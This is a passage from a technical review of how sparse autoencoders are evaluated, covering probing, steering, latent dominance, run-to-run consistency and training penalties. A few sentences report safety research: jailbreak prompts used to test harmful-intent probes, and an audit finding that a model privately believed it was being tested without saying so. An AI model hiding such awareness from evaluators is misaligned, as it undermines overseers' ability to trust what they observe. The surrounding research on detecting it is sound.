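In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) chose probing as their task and looked for conditions in which a dictionary ought to help. An ordinary probe learns a weight for every entry of the activation vector, so with few or unreliable examples it can fit chance patterns in the data. A probe that uses only a few latents is less able to do this, and if each latent stands for one concept, it should rely on the relevant ones.

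They collected 113 datasets of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a headline ran on the front page or whether one sentence logically follows from another. They took activations from layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B at the last token of each text. The SAE probes were k-sparse probes like SAEBench's, with 16 or 128 latents from Gemma Scope's JumpReLU dictionaries. The baselines were five standard classifiers trained on the raw activations. The score was the AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect classifier.

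Reporting the best test score from each side would favour the side with more probes. To avoid that, they simulated someone who has to choose a probe before seeing the test data, a method they call the "quiver of arrows":

1. Train the baseline probes and the SAE probes.
2. Pick the probe with the highest AUC on validation data.
3. Record the AUC of that probe on separate test data.
4. Repeat without the SAE probes and compare the two results.

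Suppose the best baseline scores 0.90 in validation and an SAE probe scores 0.91, but their test scores are 0.89 and 0.88. Someone choosing by validation score would pick the SAE probe and get a slightly lower test score than if it had not been an option. Something similar happened with plenty of balanced data, where SAE probes were selected on 14 of the 113 datasets and the average test score fell slightly.

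They then made the conditions harder:

| Condition | What changed | Result of using SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No average improvement |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No average improvement |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful improvement |
| Covariate shift | Test texts of a different kind, on 8 datasets | Often worse |

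Under label noise and covariate shift, the validation data doesn't resemble the test data, so the study compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression, a standard linear classifier.

One failure under covariate shift shows how a latent's readable description can mislead. A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 at finding the phrase in English sentences. When the researchers translated the sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64 because it didn't fire on the French phrase at all. The description was accurate for English text but didn't indicate that the latent would miss the phrase in French.

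An earlier test at Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each latent's highest value over the whole text. In their main experiments, Kantamneni and colleagues used only the last token. When they switched to the highest value on 60 datasets, SAE probes beat the last-token baselines 19.6% of the time, up from 2.2%. They then gave the baselines a comparable advantage, using a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, and the rate fell to 8.7%. In a forum post about the project, *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers write that promising results for SAEs kept disappearing once they found a strong baseline.

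The same study compared eight designs, published between October 2023 and December 2024, using dictionaries of 16,000 latents for one layer of Gemma-2-2B. It scored each design by its best average probing result at any L0. Newer designs did slightly better, but the trend wasn't statistically significant and the improvement was much smaller than the variation in scores. The forum post concludes that reconstruction loss may not be a great proxy for the tasks people care about.

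In the researchers' preliminary tests on Gemma-2-9B, however, dictionaries with a higher L0 gave better probes, and a higher L0 normally improves reconstruction too. So better reconstruction may help probing when it comes from using more latents. The researchers couldn't detect a benefit from the better reconstruction that new designs offer at the same L0, though noise could have hidden a small one.

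### Detecting and steering concepts

Probing tests only how well information can be read from a model's activations. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) also tested steering, which changes a model's output by adding a direction to its activations. It used 500 concepts for each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. The concepts came from published descriptions of Gemma Scope latents, so each had a latent that was supposed to represent it.

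For every concept, a language model wrote 72 texts that expressed it, and they added 72 that didn't. These 144 examples were enough to train the baselines. The simplest, difference-in-means, subtracts one average activation from another:

$$w = \text{mean}(x \mid \text{concept present}) - \text{mean}(x \mid \text{concept absent})$$

The result is a direction w, as it is for a latent. Researchers detect the concept by measuring how far an activation points along w, and steer towards it by adding a multiple of w to the activation. The detection test included difficult negative examples, which use a word related to the concept in another sense.

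For steering, the model answered ordinary instructions while researchers intervened on its activations. A language model then rated each answer 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it included the concept (c), whether it followed the instruction (i) and whether it was fluent (f). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

$$\frac{3}{1/c + 1/i + 1/f}$$

Ratings of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5, and a zero on any question makes the whole score zero. This matters because strong steering tends to insert the concept but make the answer less sensible. Wu and colleagues used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength for each method and concept, then tested it on the other half.

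| Method | Detection (AUC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA (light fine-tuning) | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 (one direction trained for both jobs) | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference-in-means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE latent, chosen by its description | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE latent, chosen with labelled examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |

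LoRA trains a small add-on to the model's weights. ReFT-r1 is Wu and colleagues' own method.

For detection, much of the SAE's deficit came from using descriptions to pick latents. When the researchers used the training examples to pick the latent instead, the SAE's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. That is close to the best methods, but hardly better than a classifier that counts words in the text without using the model's internals.

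Choosing a better detector didn't improve steering, where the score fell from 0.165 to 0.157. Detection and steering also differed for the linear probe, which detected concepts almost as well as any method but steered worse than the SAE. Prompting scored more than five times as high as the SAE on steering.

### Harmful requests

In the March 2025 report, DeepMind researchers, including some who had designed the Gated and JumpReLU SAEs, tested whether a probe could detect that a user wants something harmful, even when the request includes a jailbreak, which is text meant to get the model to comply. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 others from different datasets, with jailbreaks that weren't in the training set. Some of the test prompts only looked harmful, such as a request to repeat an alarming text in capital letters.

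An ordinary linear probe on Gemma 2 9B's activations reached an AUC of 1.0 on familiar prompts and 0.999 on new ones. A probe on a single latent could not fit the training prompts. Probes on about 20 latents did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on new ones, the reverse of what the team had predicted. Gemma Scope's dictionaries had not been trained on the model's own chat replies, so the team trained them further on chat data, which closed only about half the gap.

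One result supports the concern for reconstruction. Linear probes trained on the dictionary's reconstruction of each activation, without sparse selection, scored only about 0.002 below probes on the original activations on familiar test prompts, but about 0.04 to 0.05 below them on new prompts. The dictionary therefore left out information that helps to recognise harmful intent in unfamiliar prompts, which is the loss that defenders of the frontier warn about.

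Smith and colleagues gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority "for the moment". They say their probing result alone wouldn't have justified this, but other groups had found negative results on probing, steering and unlearning at about the same time. They also think future work should focus much less on improving the tradeoff between reconstruction and sparsity and more on fixing known faults, such as feature absorption, and they cite Matryoshka SAEs as an encouraging example. In their own tests, they accepted slightly worse reconstruction to remove latents that fire very often.

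In these three studies, dictionaries with designs near the top of the frontier did worse on the tasks tested than alternatives that need little compute. This does not show that gains on the frontier are useless. Only Kantamneni and colleagues compared designs with different frontiers on the same task, and the trend they found was too small to distinguish from noise. Still, if the gains had produced useful latents at the rate researchers hoped, more than a year of new designs should have made a larger difference.

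### Concepts nobody has named yet

The baselines in these studies require someone to know the concept in advance, because a linear probe needs labelled examples and a prompt needs a description of what to do. A dictionary learns from unlabelled text, so it can contain a latent for something nobody thought to look for. An auditor who doesn't know what is wrong with a model can't train a probe to find it. According to this reply, the studies tested how well dictionaries can be used to act on known concepts, when their real use is finding unknown ones. Wu and colleagues accept that supervised methods require known concepts, and suggest that these methods and dictionaries can complement each other.

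Among the latents that best separated harmful prompts from harmless ones, the DeepMind team noticed one that seemed to fire on question marks. Only the harmless dataset contained questions, so a probe could have scored well by detecting questions instead of harm. The team corrected this before running the comparison, so the ordinary probes also benefited from a discovery made with SAEs. The researchers doubt they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, unless they had read through the data by hand.

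Kantamneni and colleagues found two similar problems. In a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, one latent often disagreed with the labels, and many of those labels turned out to be wrong. A majority vote of three language models disagreed with about 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000 sentences. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, a latent for punctuation separated the classes well because the AI texts more often ended in a full stop.

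But the researchers then reproduced both findings without a dictionary. Logistic regression's predictions also differed from the labels on the same kind of mislabelled sentence. When the researchers ran the probe for AI-written text over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation.

These reproductions weaken the examples but don't fully answer the reply. Both findings were first made with a dictionary, and reproducing a finding is easier than discovering it. A probe also gives one direction for the whole difference between two classes, whereas latents can separate several independent differences. Finally, the probe needed labeled datasets, and someone searching a model for an unknown fault may have no two classes to compare.

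If dictionaries are for discovery, researchers should score them on discovery rather than on the reconstruction–sparsity frontier. They can hide a bad behaviour in a model, give an auditor the dictionary, and record how often the auditor finds the behaviour. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, used this kind of test on a different tool, the natural language autoencoder. It consists of two language models, one that describes an activation in words and another that tries to rebuild the activation from the description.

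AI agents equipped with this tool did better than baselines at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without access to the model's training data. Anthropic also used the tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release. The audit found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this, and the researchers supported these findings with independent methods.

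Training here rewarded only accurate reconstruction, and the descriptions became more informative as it went on. Reconstruction can therefore be a good training target when the intermediate code consists of words. But a method that encodes in words is an alternative to sparse dictionaries for discovery, and it can't be placed on the reconstruction–sparsity frontier because it has no L0.

### When the task is at fault

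A poor result on a task can also reflect the task itself, the layer or the choice of latent. Smith and colleagues came to doubt that even an ideal dictionary should have won their own test. They suggest several explanations:

- "Harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of a few of the model's concepts, since it depends on the judgement of whoever labelled the data.
- The dictionary may lack latents for some of the relevant concepts, or have learned them badly.
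- The dictionary may represent misleading patterns in the training prompts just as well as the useful ones, so a probe limited to a few latents has no reason to prefer the useful ones.

Only the middle explanation describes a fault that better training could fix. Kantamneni and colleagues similarly say of their own study that even the model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage.

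In *AxBench*, the steering gap between difference-in-means and the SAE depended on the layer. In Gemma-2-9B, difference-in-means scored 0.322 to the SAE's 0.191 at layer 20, but only 0.158 to 0.140 at layer 31, where neither method worked well. A study that used only layer 31 would have found the two methods nearly tied.

The best answer to *AxBench* so far has come from changing how latents are chosen. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, suspected that the published descriptions were the problem and labelled latents another way. They took posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums, on subjects from cooking to law, where users tag each post with its topics. For each latent and tag, they measured how well the share of a post's tokens on which the latent fired predicted the tag. After removing rare tags and latents that showed little sign of affecting the output, they kept the 50 best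 matches per forum. They then steered Gemma-2-9B with those latents, at a strength chosen for each one.

On several forums, the latents steered about as well as *AxBench*'s LoRA baseline and far better than the SAEs in the original study, but not as well as prompting. Latents from very sparse dictionaries, with an L0 around 10, steered about as well as those from denser ones, so high sparsity doesn't seem to matter much here. A later section covers whether readable latents steer better in general.

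The comparison with LoRA is uneven because the concepts differ from *AxBench*'s and because Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the tags that some latent matched well, whereas Wu and colleagues sampled theirs without checking for a good match. Simpler concepts probably helped too, since prompting also improved. Jørgensen and Hansen respond that the gap between latents and prompting mostly closed on the rating for including the concept, which easier concepts alone wouldn't explain.

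The result makes it likely that *AxBench* underrated the directions in the dictionary, but finding those directions took labelled data. Anyone who uses the result to defend dictionaries can't also argue that they are better because they need no labels, at least for steering towards a concept that someone has already named. Jørgensen and Hansen see the practical value mainly in research. They describe steering with latents as controlled damage to the model, useful mainly for checking whether a latent's label matches its effect.

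### Neurons as a baseline

If probes are an unfair comparison because they need labels, the model's own neurons are a fairer one, since they need neither labels nor training. The 2026 work described in the opening section disputes the idea that neurons are hard to read, which was an important reason for building dictionaries. Cammarata objects to the whole approach of designing ever more sophisticated reconstruction objectives while usually ignoring the network's own units.

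Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks. An AI agent or a simple similarity search chose the neurons based on what makes them fire and what they add to the model's output. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered the model about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. The headline results group the trained methods together, so they don't give a separate score for sparse dictionaries.

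Tigges and colleagues measured something closer to L0 and the spliced-in loss. They kept only the strongest 7.8% of neuron activations in the part of the model they studied, and the prediction loss rose by 2.9%. For a model with a loss of 2.0, that would be about 0.06 nats. This meant keeping 320 of 4,096 neurons in each layer, according to *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026). That is more units than most published dictionaries use, but they did this in every layer at once, whereas a spliced-in test usually replaces only one.

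The post by inneratom-ai also tested 23 models, allowing each the same rise in loss. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, down from 37.9% to 21.5% across the Gemma 3 family, but the number needed per token grew about twentyfold. Explaining a large model through neurons would therefore mean reading more of them for each token.

Tigges and colleagues also report that a judge given a neuron's description could distinguish passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. Automated interpretability scores for dictionaries come from different models and procedures, so this doesn't show that neurons are easier to describe than latents. Direct comparisons of the two have given conflicting results. Arora and colleagues found that neurons were as sparse a basis as SAEs. Kantamneni and colleagues cite a study in which latents were worse than neurons at separating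 geographic facts, while Jørgensen and Hansen cite one that found latents more likely than neurons to represent a single concept. A dictionary that doesn't beat neurons on a task isn't worth training for that task, and most downstream comparisons so far don't include neurons.

### Tasks as targets

In late 2025, the DeepMind team extended its position from dictionaries to interpretability in general. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes the team's move away from reverse-engineering whole models towards work on concrete safety problems, with progress measured on "proxy tasks" that stand in for a larger safety goal. It advises researchers to try simple methods first and add complexity only after baselines fail. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, supports this advice with Anthropic's work on a Claude model that could tell when it was being evaluated, where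 simple steering worked better than more complex methods.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in a similar direction. Its long-term aim had been to break models down completely into interpretable components, but Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that over the past year the team has put more weight on research likely to help safety work within about 18 months, such as monitoring models and tracing the causes of bad behaviour.

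*Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review that broadly supports the DeepMind approach, warns that Goodhart's law also applies to proxy tasks, so a task can become a bad measure once people optimise for it. Even before anyone had done so, the harmful-intent test nearly measured the wrong thing. Without the correction for question marks, a dictionary with a good question-mark latent would have scored well at detecting harm.

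Optimising for one task could also make a dictionary worse at others. Kantamneni and colleagues' probes worked best at the highest L0 available, so a designer who cared only about probing would keep raising L0. Taken to the limit, this would produce a dense code that works very well for probing but that people can't read.

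## The case for requirements on the dictionary as a whole

A task score covers only the latents that the task uses. The automated interpretability score covers more, but it judges each latent alone and averages the results. If every latent in a dictionary fired only on French text, the average would be nearly perfect, but the dictionary could explain nothing except French. Some researchers therefore want to decide what the whole set of latents is for and derive the tests from that.

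Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the fullest version of this view. They take a dictionary's purpose to be attribution, which means tracing a model's output back to the parts that produced it. Attribution helps a reader only if those parts have clear meanings. If an attribution method finds that a model's answer depended on the word "Socrates" in the syllogism about mortality, the model may still have been responding to the name, to its place as the subject of a premise, or just to a capital letter. Zhang and Wang want latents to be "atomic interpretable units" that a person can understand and that attribution doesn't need to break down further.

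### Five requirements

In the ideal case, each latent stands for one concept and each concept has one latent. Four requirements follow from that match, and a fifth comes from the limits of human readers:

| What has to hold | Zhang and Wang's name for it | What they measure instead |
|---|---|---|
| No concept has more than one latent | Non-redundancy | Similarity between latents' directions |
| Every concept has a latent | Completeness | Reconstruction error, spliced-in loss |
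| No latent stands for more than one concept | Monosemanticity | Interpretability scores |
| Every latent stands for some concept | No dead units | Share of latents that almost never fire |
| Few latents fire on any one input | Per-input sparsity | L0 |

The first four requirements can all hold only if the dictionary has the right number of latents. Suppose a layer represents red, blue and green. A dictionary with two latents must leave out a colour or use one latent for two colours. A dictionary with four must have an idle latent or two latents for the same colour. The fifth requirement is separate, because a dictionary could match the concepts perfectly and still fire a thousand latents on one token, too many for anyone to read.

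The frontier therefore covers two of the five requirements, and Zhang and Wang keep both. They object that researchers have added one score after another without an objective that explains why each is needed. Their derivation is sound, but it assumes a list of concepts at a fixed level of detail. Nobody has such a list for a real model, so the right-hand column of the table contains only stand-ins. Meeting the five requirements also doesn't show that the model itself uses the latents, and neither does independent additivity in the description-length proposal.

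### Dominant latents

Monosemanticity is a property of one latent and redundancy is a property of a pair, so a score for the whole dictionary has to give each latent some weight. Most scores weight them equally. Zhang and Wang object that a few latents account for much of the activation, and so turn up in many explanations. They define a latent's dominance on an input x as its share of the total activation:

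$$\rho_i(x) = \frac{|h_i(x)|}{\sum_j |h_j(x)|}$$

If three latents fire at 6, 3 and 1, their shares of the total are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Averaging a latent's share over many inputs gives its mean dominance.

Zhang and Wang evaluated more than 600 SAEs. In the median dictionary, the ten latents that fire most often carried 7.8% of the activation on an input. If all latents carried equal shares, ten out of 16,384 would carry 0.06%. Half of the total activation came from 3.3% of the latents. A single latent carried as much as 60%.

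Sparser dictionaries tended to concentrate activation more. For GPT-2 small, dominance rose with sparsity in 17 of 18 combinations of design and dictionary size, though each correlation rests on three dictionaries. ReLU and p-annealing dictionaries from SAEBench showed the same strong pattern on Gemma-2-2B, but TopK and BatchTopK showed almost none. Part of the rise is arithmetic. A latent that fires on every token at a typical strength has a share of about 1/L0, so its share rises from 1% at an L0 of 100 to 5% at an L0 of 20 even if its meaning stays the same. Zhang and Wang leave open whether pressure for sparsity separates activations into finer concepts or mainly suppresses the weaker latents.

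### An interpretability score that accounts for dominance

Their interpretability measure, Dominance-Aware Monosemanticity Evaluation (DAME), splits a dictionary's latents into four groups by mean dominance and samples 20 from each. For each latent, a language model receives the 20 passages where it fires most strongly, without the activation values, and writes an explanation of at most 15 words, a limit meant to prevent lists of unrelated meanings. The model is then given three new passages, one each from the high, middle and low parts of the latent's activation range, and uses the explanation to rank them by activation. The score is the share of rankings that are exactly right, and random guessing would score about 17%.

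Ranking addresses a weakness of yes-or-no tests. Suppose a latent fires on mentions of Socrates or Los Angeles, which together make up 0.01% of tokens. Random test passages will rarely contain either, so an explanation that names only Socrates can look perfect. In a controlled test with 80 artificial latents, Zhang and Wang swapped the high and middle activations in the explanations. The correct explanation scored higher than the swapped one for all 80 latents under DAME, and for at most 22 under yes-or-no scoring.

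DAME reports a score for each group and can also combine the scores into one average weighted by mean dominance. If a latent with a mean dominance of 3% scores 0.5 and one with 1% scores 0.8, the weighted average is 0.575, while the plain average is 0.65.

The most dominant quarter of latents averaged 61.8%, compared with 64.1% for the rest. The gap appeared in 65% of dictionaries, and it persisted when Zhang and Wang compared latents that fire equally often. It was largest for BatchTopK (5.9 points) and TopK (5.1). Gated and JumpReLU showed no significant gap, perhaps because their dictionaries weren't very sparse. The median Gated dictionary fired 1,383 latents per token, more than the activation has entries. In a separate test on artificial data with 128 known concepts, dominant latents matched a single concept significantly less cleanly than the others in 71 of 105 dictionaries.

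The effect seems real but small, at 2.3 points. It supports checking dominant latents separately, but it doesn't show that they are unreadable.

Dominant latents were also more redundant. Zhang and Wang counted two latents as redundant if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. In the median dictionary, a latent in the most dominant quarter had 1.64 times as many such near-duplicates as the average active latent.

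Some near-duplicates divide one effect between different contexts, which Zhang and Wang call feature sharding. In a TopK dictionary for Pythia-160M, one latent fired on "the" and another on possessives such as "whose". They fired 316 and 57 times in a sample of text, but only seven times together. When Zhang and Wang added each direction to activations where neither latent was firing, both raised the model's score for the same next token by a similar amount. Someone tracing an output would attribute it to one latent or the other depending on the context, even though the two have much the same effect. Reconstruction and L0 wouldn't reveal this. This is a single example, but in a broader analysis, 21.5% of the near-duplicate pairs fired in largely separate places.

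Dominance measures how much a latent adds to the reconstruction. Zhang and Wang describe dominant latents as the ones that contribute most to the model's computation, but later layers may make little use of a large addition.

### How the requirements relate to existing scores

If the five requirements capture what a dictionary needs, dictionaries that meet them should do better on the downstream scores. Zhang and Wang tested this on 246 dictionaries from SAEBench. They used loss recovered as a proxy for completeness, the automated interpretability score for monosemanticity, and a count of near-duplicate latents for non-redundancy. For some scores, they combined two requirements by multiplying a dictionary's ranks on each. A rank correlation of 1 means two orderings agree completely, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other.

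| Downstream score | Requirement compared with it | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| RAVEL | Completeness | 0.971 |
| TPP | Completeness | 0.768 |
| Unlearning | Monosemanticity | 0.494 |
| SCR | Completeness and monosemanticity | 0.459 |
| Sparse probing | Completeness and monosemanticity | 0.258 |
| Absorption | Non-redundancy and monosemanticity | 0.248 |

Zhang and Wang had expected RAVEL and TPP to depend on non-redundancy and monosemanticity, since both tests edit one concept and check that others stay the same. But the combination correlated negatively with RAVEL scores at every dictionary size, and its correlation with TPP scores reached only 0.231, at the largest size. They explain that an edit can't work unless the dictionary has captured the concept. This is plausible, but they offered it after seeing the result. The correlations for sparse probing and absorption are weak, so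 the requirements account for little of the variation in those scores.

Loss recovered and the automated interpretability score were negatively correlated, at −0.66 overall and −0.88 among dictionaries of 4,096 latents. L0 probably explains much of this, because it varies widely across the dictionaries, and firing more latents improves reconstruction but makes each one harder to describe. For the same reason, the 0.971 for RAVEL doesn't show that a better design at a fixed L0 would get a better RAVEL score.

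Zhang and Wang also combined L0, reconstruction error and the share of dead latents into one ranking and compared it with DAME. The correlation was 0.71 for the most dominant quarter of latents and 0.36 for all latents. The top ten dictionaries in each ranking had only one or two in common. These measures are therefore a rough guide to whether dominant latents are readable, but a poor way to pick the best dictionary.

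### Whether the same latents come back

The one-to-one match has another consequence, which Zhang and Wang don't include in their five. If two dictionaries each had one latent for every concept on the same list, each latent in one would match a latent in the other. Researchers can test this without knowing the list by training a dictionary twice, with different random seeds for the starting weights, and checking whether the latents match.

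Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran this test with TopK SAEs trained on the same text in the same order. They paired latents with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, once using encoder weights and once using decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The shared fraction was 42% in dictionaries of 32,768 latents for Pythia-160M and 30% in dictionaries of 131,072 for Llama 3 8B. When they trained Pythia SAEs with nine seeds, about 35% of a dictionary's latents had no match in any of the other eight.

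Many unmatched latents were readable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865 out of 1. Its closest match in the other dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10 and fired on characters inside longer words. A single training run can therefore miss readable latents that another run finds, which is also evidence against completeness.

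Paulo and Belrose found that ReLU and Gated SAEs were more repeatable than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. TopK reconstructs better than ReLU at a given L0, so between these two, the one with better reconstruction was less repeatable.

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, found the opposite ranking, with TopK and BatchTopK the most consistent across runs of seven designs on Pythia-160M. They propose measuring consistency with the mean correlation coefficient from the opening section, applied to two learned dictionaries instead of a learned and a true one. TopK scored about 0.80. They argue that researchers should report this consistency as a standard score, because nobody can reuse a label for a latent that appears in only one run, or replicate a finding that depends on that latent.

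The 0.80 is an average similarity, while Paulo and Belrose's 42% is the share of latents that pass a strict threshold, so the two aren't directly comparable. Song and colleagues also chose each design's settings to maximize consistency, and used smaller dictionaries for a different part of the model. The two studies don't settle which design is more repeatable.

Song and colleagues' other results show that the score is meaningful. The rarest latents averaged a similarity of 0.51 to their partners in another run, and the most frequent averaged 0.96. When a language model rated how closely the descriptions of paired latents matched on a ten-point scale, the pairs with the most similar latents averaged 8.28 and those with the least similar averaged 1.71.

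Consistency can also help choose L0, which the reconstruction-sparsity frontier does not determine. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that about 64% of latents were stable across seeds when 64 fired per token, 56% when 128 did, and almost none when 256 did. Measuring stability directly requires training several dictionaries, but the paper also predicted which latents would be stable from six statistics of a single run, with an AUC of 0.869.

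*Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* both adopted the strict matching test. The second paper compared BatchTopK dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B with a version trained on 500 million tokens. After 5 million tokens, loss recovered was already close to that version's, but only 2% of latents matched, compared with 29% after 50 million.

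### Agreement and truth

Separate training runs can agree on the same flawed dictionary. Principal component analysis gives the same hard-to-interpret directions every time on the same data. The training loss favours absorption whatever the seed, so several runs could all learn an "animal" latent that doesn't activate on birds.

Song and colleagues defend consistency between runs as a stand-in for correctness. In their tests on artificial data, runs that agreed more with each other also agreed more with the true features. In the main test, the dictionary had exactly as many latents as there were features, and the right number of them fired, which removes the main reasons for runs to agree on mixtures of features.

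When Song and colleagues gave the dictionary 160 latents for 80 true features, its match with the true features was 0.95, but its match with other runs was only 0.77. They explain that several latents can match one feature equally well, so different runs pick different ones. The scoring probably adds to the gap, because the comparison with the true features includes only the 80 best-matched latents, while the comparison between runs includes all 160.

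Runs can also learn different latents that span the same subspace. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) tested this with 100 artificial features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Nearly every run recovered the other 80, but those in the plane were recovered only about a quarter of the time. Many sets of directions can describe a plane equally well, so different runs learned different sets. For such features, the plane recurs across runs, but a test that matches single latents will count this as a failure.

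### Whether canonical units exist

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They tested completeness and atomicity by comparing dictionaries of different sizes.

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues added latents from a larger GPT-2 dictionary to a smaller one. Latents with a similarity below 0.7 to every latent in the smaller dictionary usually reduced the reconstruction error, so the smaller dictionary had missed some information altogether. One of these latents fired on "make sure". Latents that resembled existing ones usually raised the error, because the dictionary then represented the same thing twice, so the researchers replaced the existing latents with these instead of adding them.

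One test of whether latents are atomic used a second SAE, with 2,304 latents, trained on the 49,152 directions of the first. The second SAE approximated each direction as a sum of about four of its own. A latent for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, Germany and several other things. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the right latent out of five 73% of the time.

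The second SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so its latents don't fully account for them. The Einstein direction may contain something that no combination of "scientist" and "German" captures. A model could also use the Einstein direction as a single unit even if it resembles the directions of related concepts. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise people to try several dictionary sizes and keep the one that suits their task.

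That advice is a problem for the one-to-one match. If "animal", "bird" and "sparrow" are all concepts, the right number of latents depends on how fine a distinction someone wants, and no dictionary meets the five requirements at every level of detail. Zhang and Wang partly accept this, since they define monosemanticity relative to a stated level of detail.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, argue that a right set does exist. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K features from a fixed list, that all combinations occur, that strengths vary freely, and that the directions don't overlap too much. Under these assumptions, they prove that no other dictionary can describe the activations exactly with fewer active latents, and that a smaller dictionary must use at least 2K latents on some inputs. The assumption that strengths vary freely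 rules out the earlier examples in which features had fixed strengths and combination latents lowered L0.

They also prove that, with a suitable L0, a dictionary that is too small should learn the most common features on the list, and larger dictionaries should keep those features and add more. They tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the latents in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had matches in all five larger sizes. Between dictionaries trained on different collections of text, 26–59% of latents matched, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis. Some general concepts that disappeared as dictionaries grew came back at the largest sizes, alongside the specific ones. On this account, feature splitting can go away as dictionaries get larger still.

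Persistence across sizes is a form of agreement between dictionaries, so the result supports a fixed list without proving that one exists. Also, 30% of the smaller dictionaries' latents were not matched at every size. Peng and colleagues used embedding models, which produce one vector for a whole text, while Leask and colleagues studied the activations of individual tokens in GPT-2 and Gemma. Both results could hold if whole texts break down into stable concepts more readily than single tokens do.

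## Whether new architectures' frontier gains brought better latents

If reconstruction at a given sparsity is a good guide to the quality of latents, SAE designs that improved the sparsity–fidelity frontier should have produced better latents, and designs that gave up some reconstruction should have produced worse ones. Since 2024, researchers have tried enough designs to check this, varying the rule for when a latent fires, the training loss and the structure of the dictionary.

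### Thresholds and very frequent latents

TopK and JumpReLU fixed a fault in ReLU dictionaries, which can't silence weak false firings without also shrinking correct activations. Suppose a latent's encoder outputs 5 when its concept is present and 0.5 on many unrelated tokens. A ReLU latent fires on all of them. Training can silence the false firings by lowering the latent's offset by 0.5, but this also reduces the correct activations to 4.5, which hurts reconstruction. A JumpReLU latent with a threshold of 1 drops the 0.5 and keeps the 5, so L0 falls without any loss of accuracy. Some of this gain doesn't require a new training method. Gao and colleagues found that training a ReLU dictionary with a weak L1 penalty and applying a threshold or TopK rule afterwards sometimes works better than training it with a stronger penalty.

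The same designs have more latents that fire on over 10% of tokens than Gated dictionaries do. In the JumpReLU study, Rajamanoharan and colleagues found that these latents tended to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of a dictionary of 131,000 latents, or fewer than 80. But if 80 latents each fired on a quarter of tokens, they would supply 20 of the active latents on a typical token. With a cut-off of 1% instead of 10%, Gated dictionaries have about as many frequent latents as JumpReLU ones, and more at high L0.

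Smith and colleagues trace these latents to the way L0 measures sparsity. If f is the share of tokens on which a latent fires, then

$$L_0 = \sum_i f_i$$

One latent that fires on half of all tokens adds 0.5 to L0, the same as fifty latents that each fire on 1%. A frequent latent therefore survives training if it reduces the error enough each time it fires. Suppose activations along one direction are either −3 or 3 on every token. Latents can't be negative, so a dictionary needs two latents pointing in opposite directions to represent both values. One of the two fires on each token and removes 9 units of squared error. A latent for a rare concept of strength 3 also removes 9 units when it fires. Each firing adds the same amount to L0, although the rare latent is probably much easier to describe.

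To discourage frequent latents, the DeepMind team added a term that grows with the square of the firing rate:

$$\lambda \sum_i f_i \left(1 + \frac{f_i}{f_0}\right)$$

The constant f₀ sets the firing rate at which the extra term starts to dominate. With f₀ at 0.1, the latent that fires on half of all tokens incurs a penalty of 3.0λ, and the fifty rare latents together incur 0.55λ. In dictionaries of 131,000 latents for the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the modified penalty largely eliminated the very frequent latents and barely changed how often the others fired. Reconstruction at a given L0 was slightly worse than for standard JumpReLU but still compared well with TopK and Gated. This partly addresses a concern from the original JumpReLU study that Gated SAEs might already be close to the best frontier possible without very frequent latents, in which case JumpReLU would have lost most of its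 lead once they were removed.

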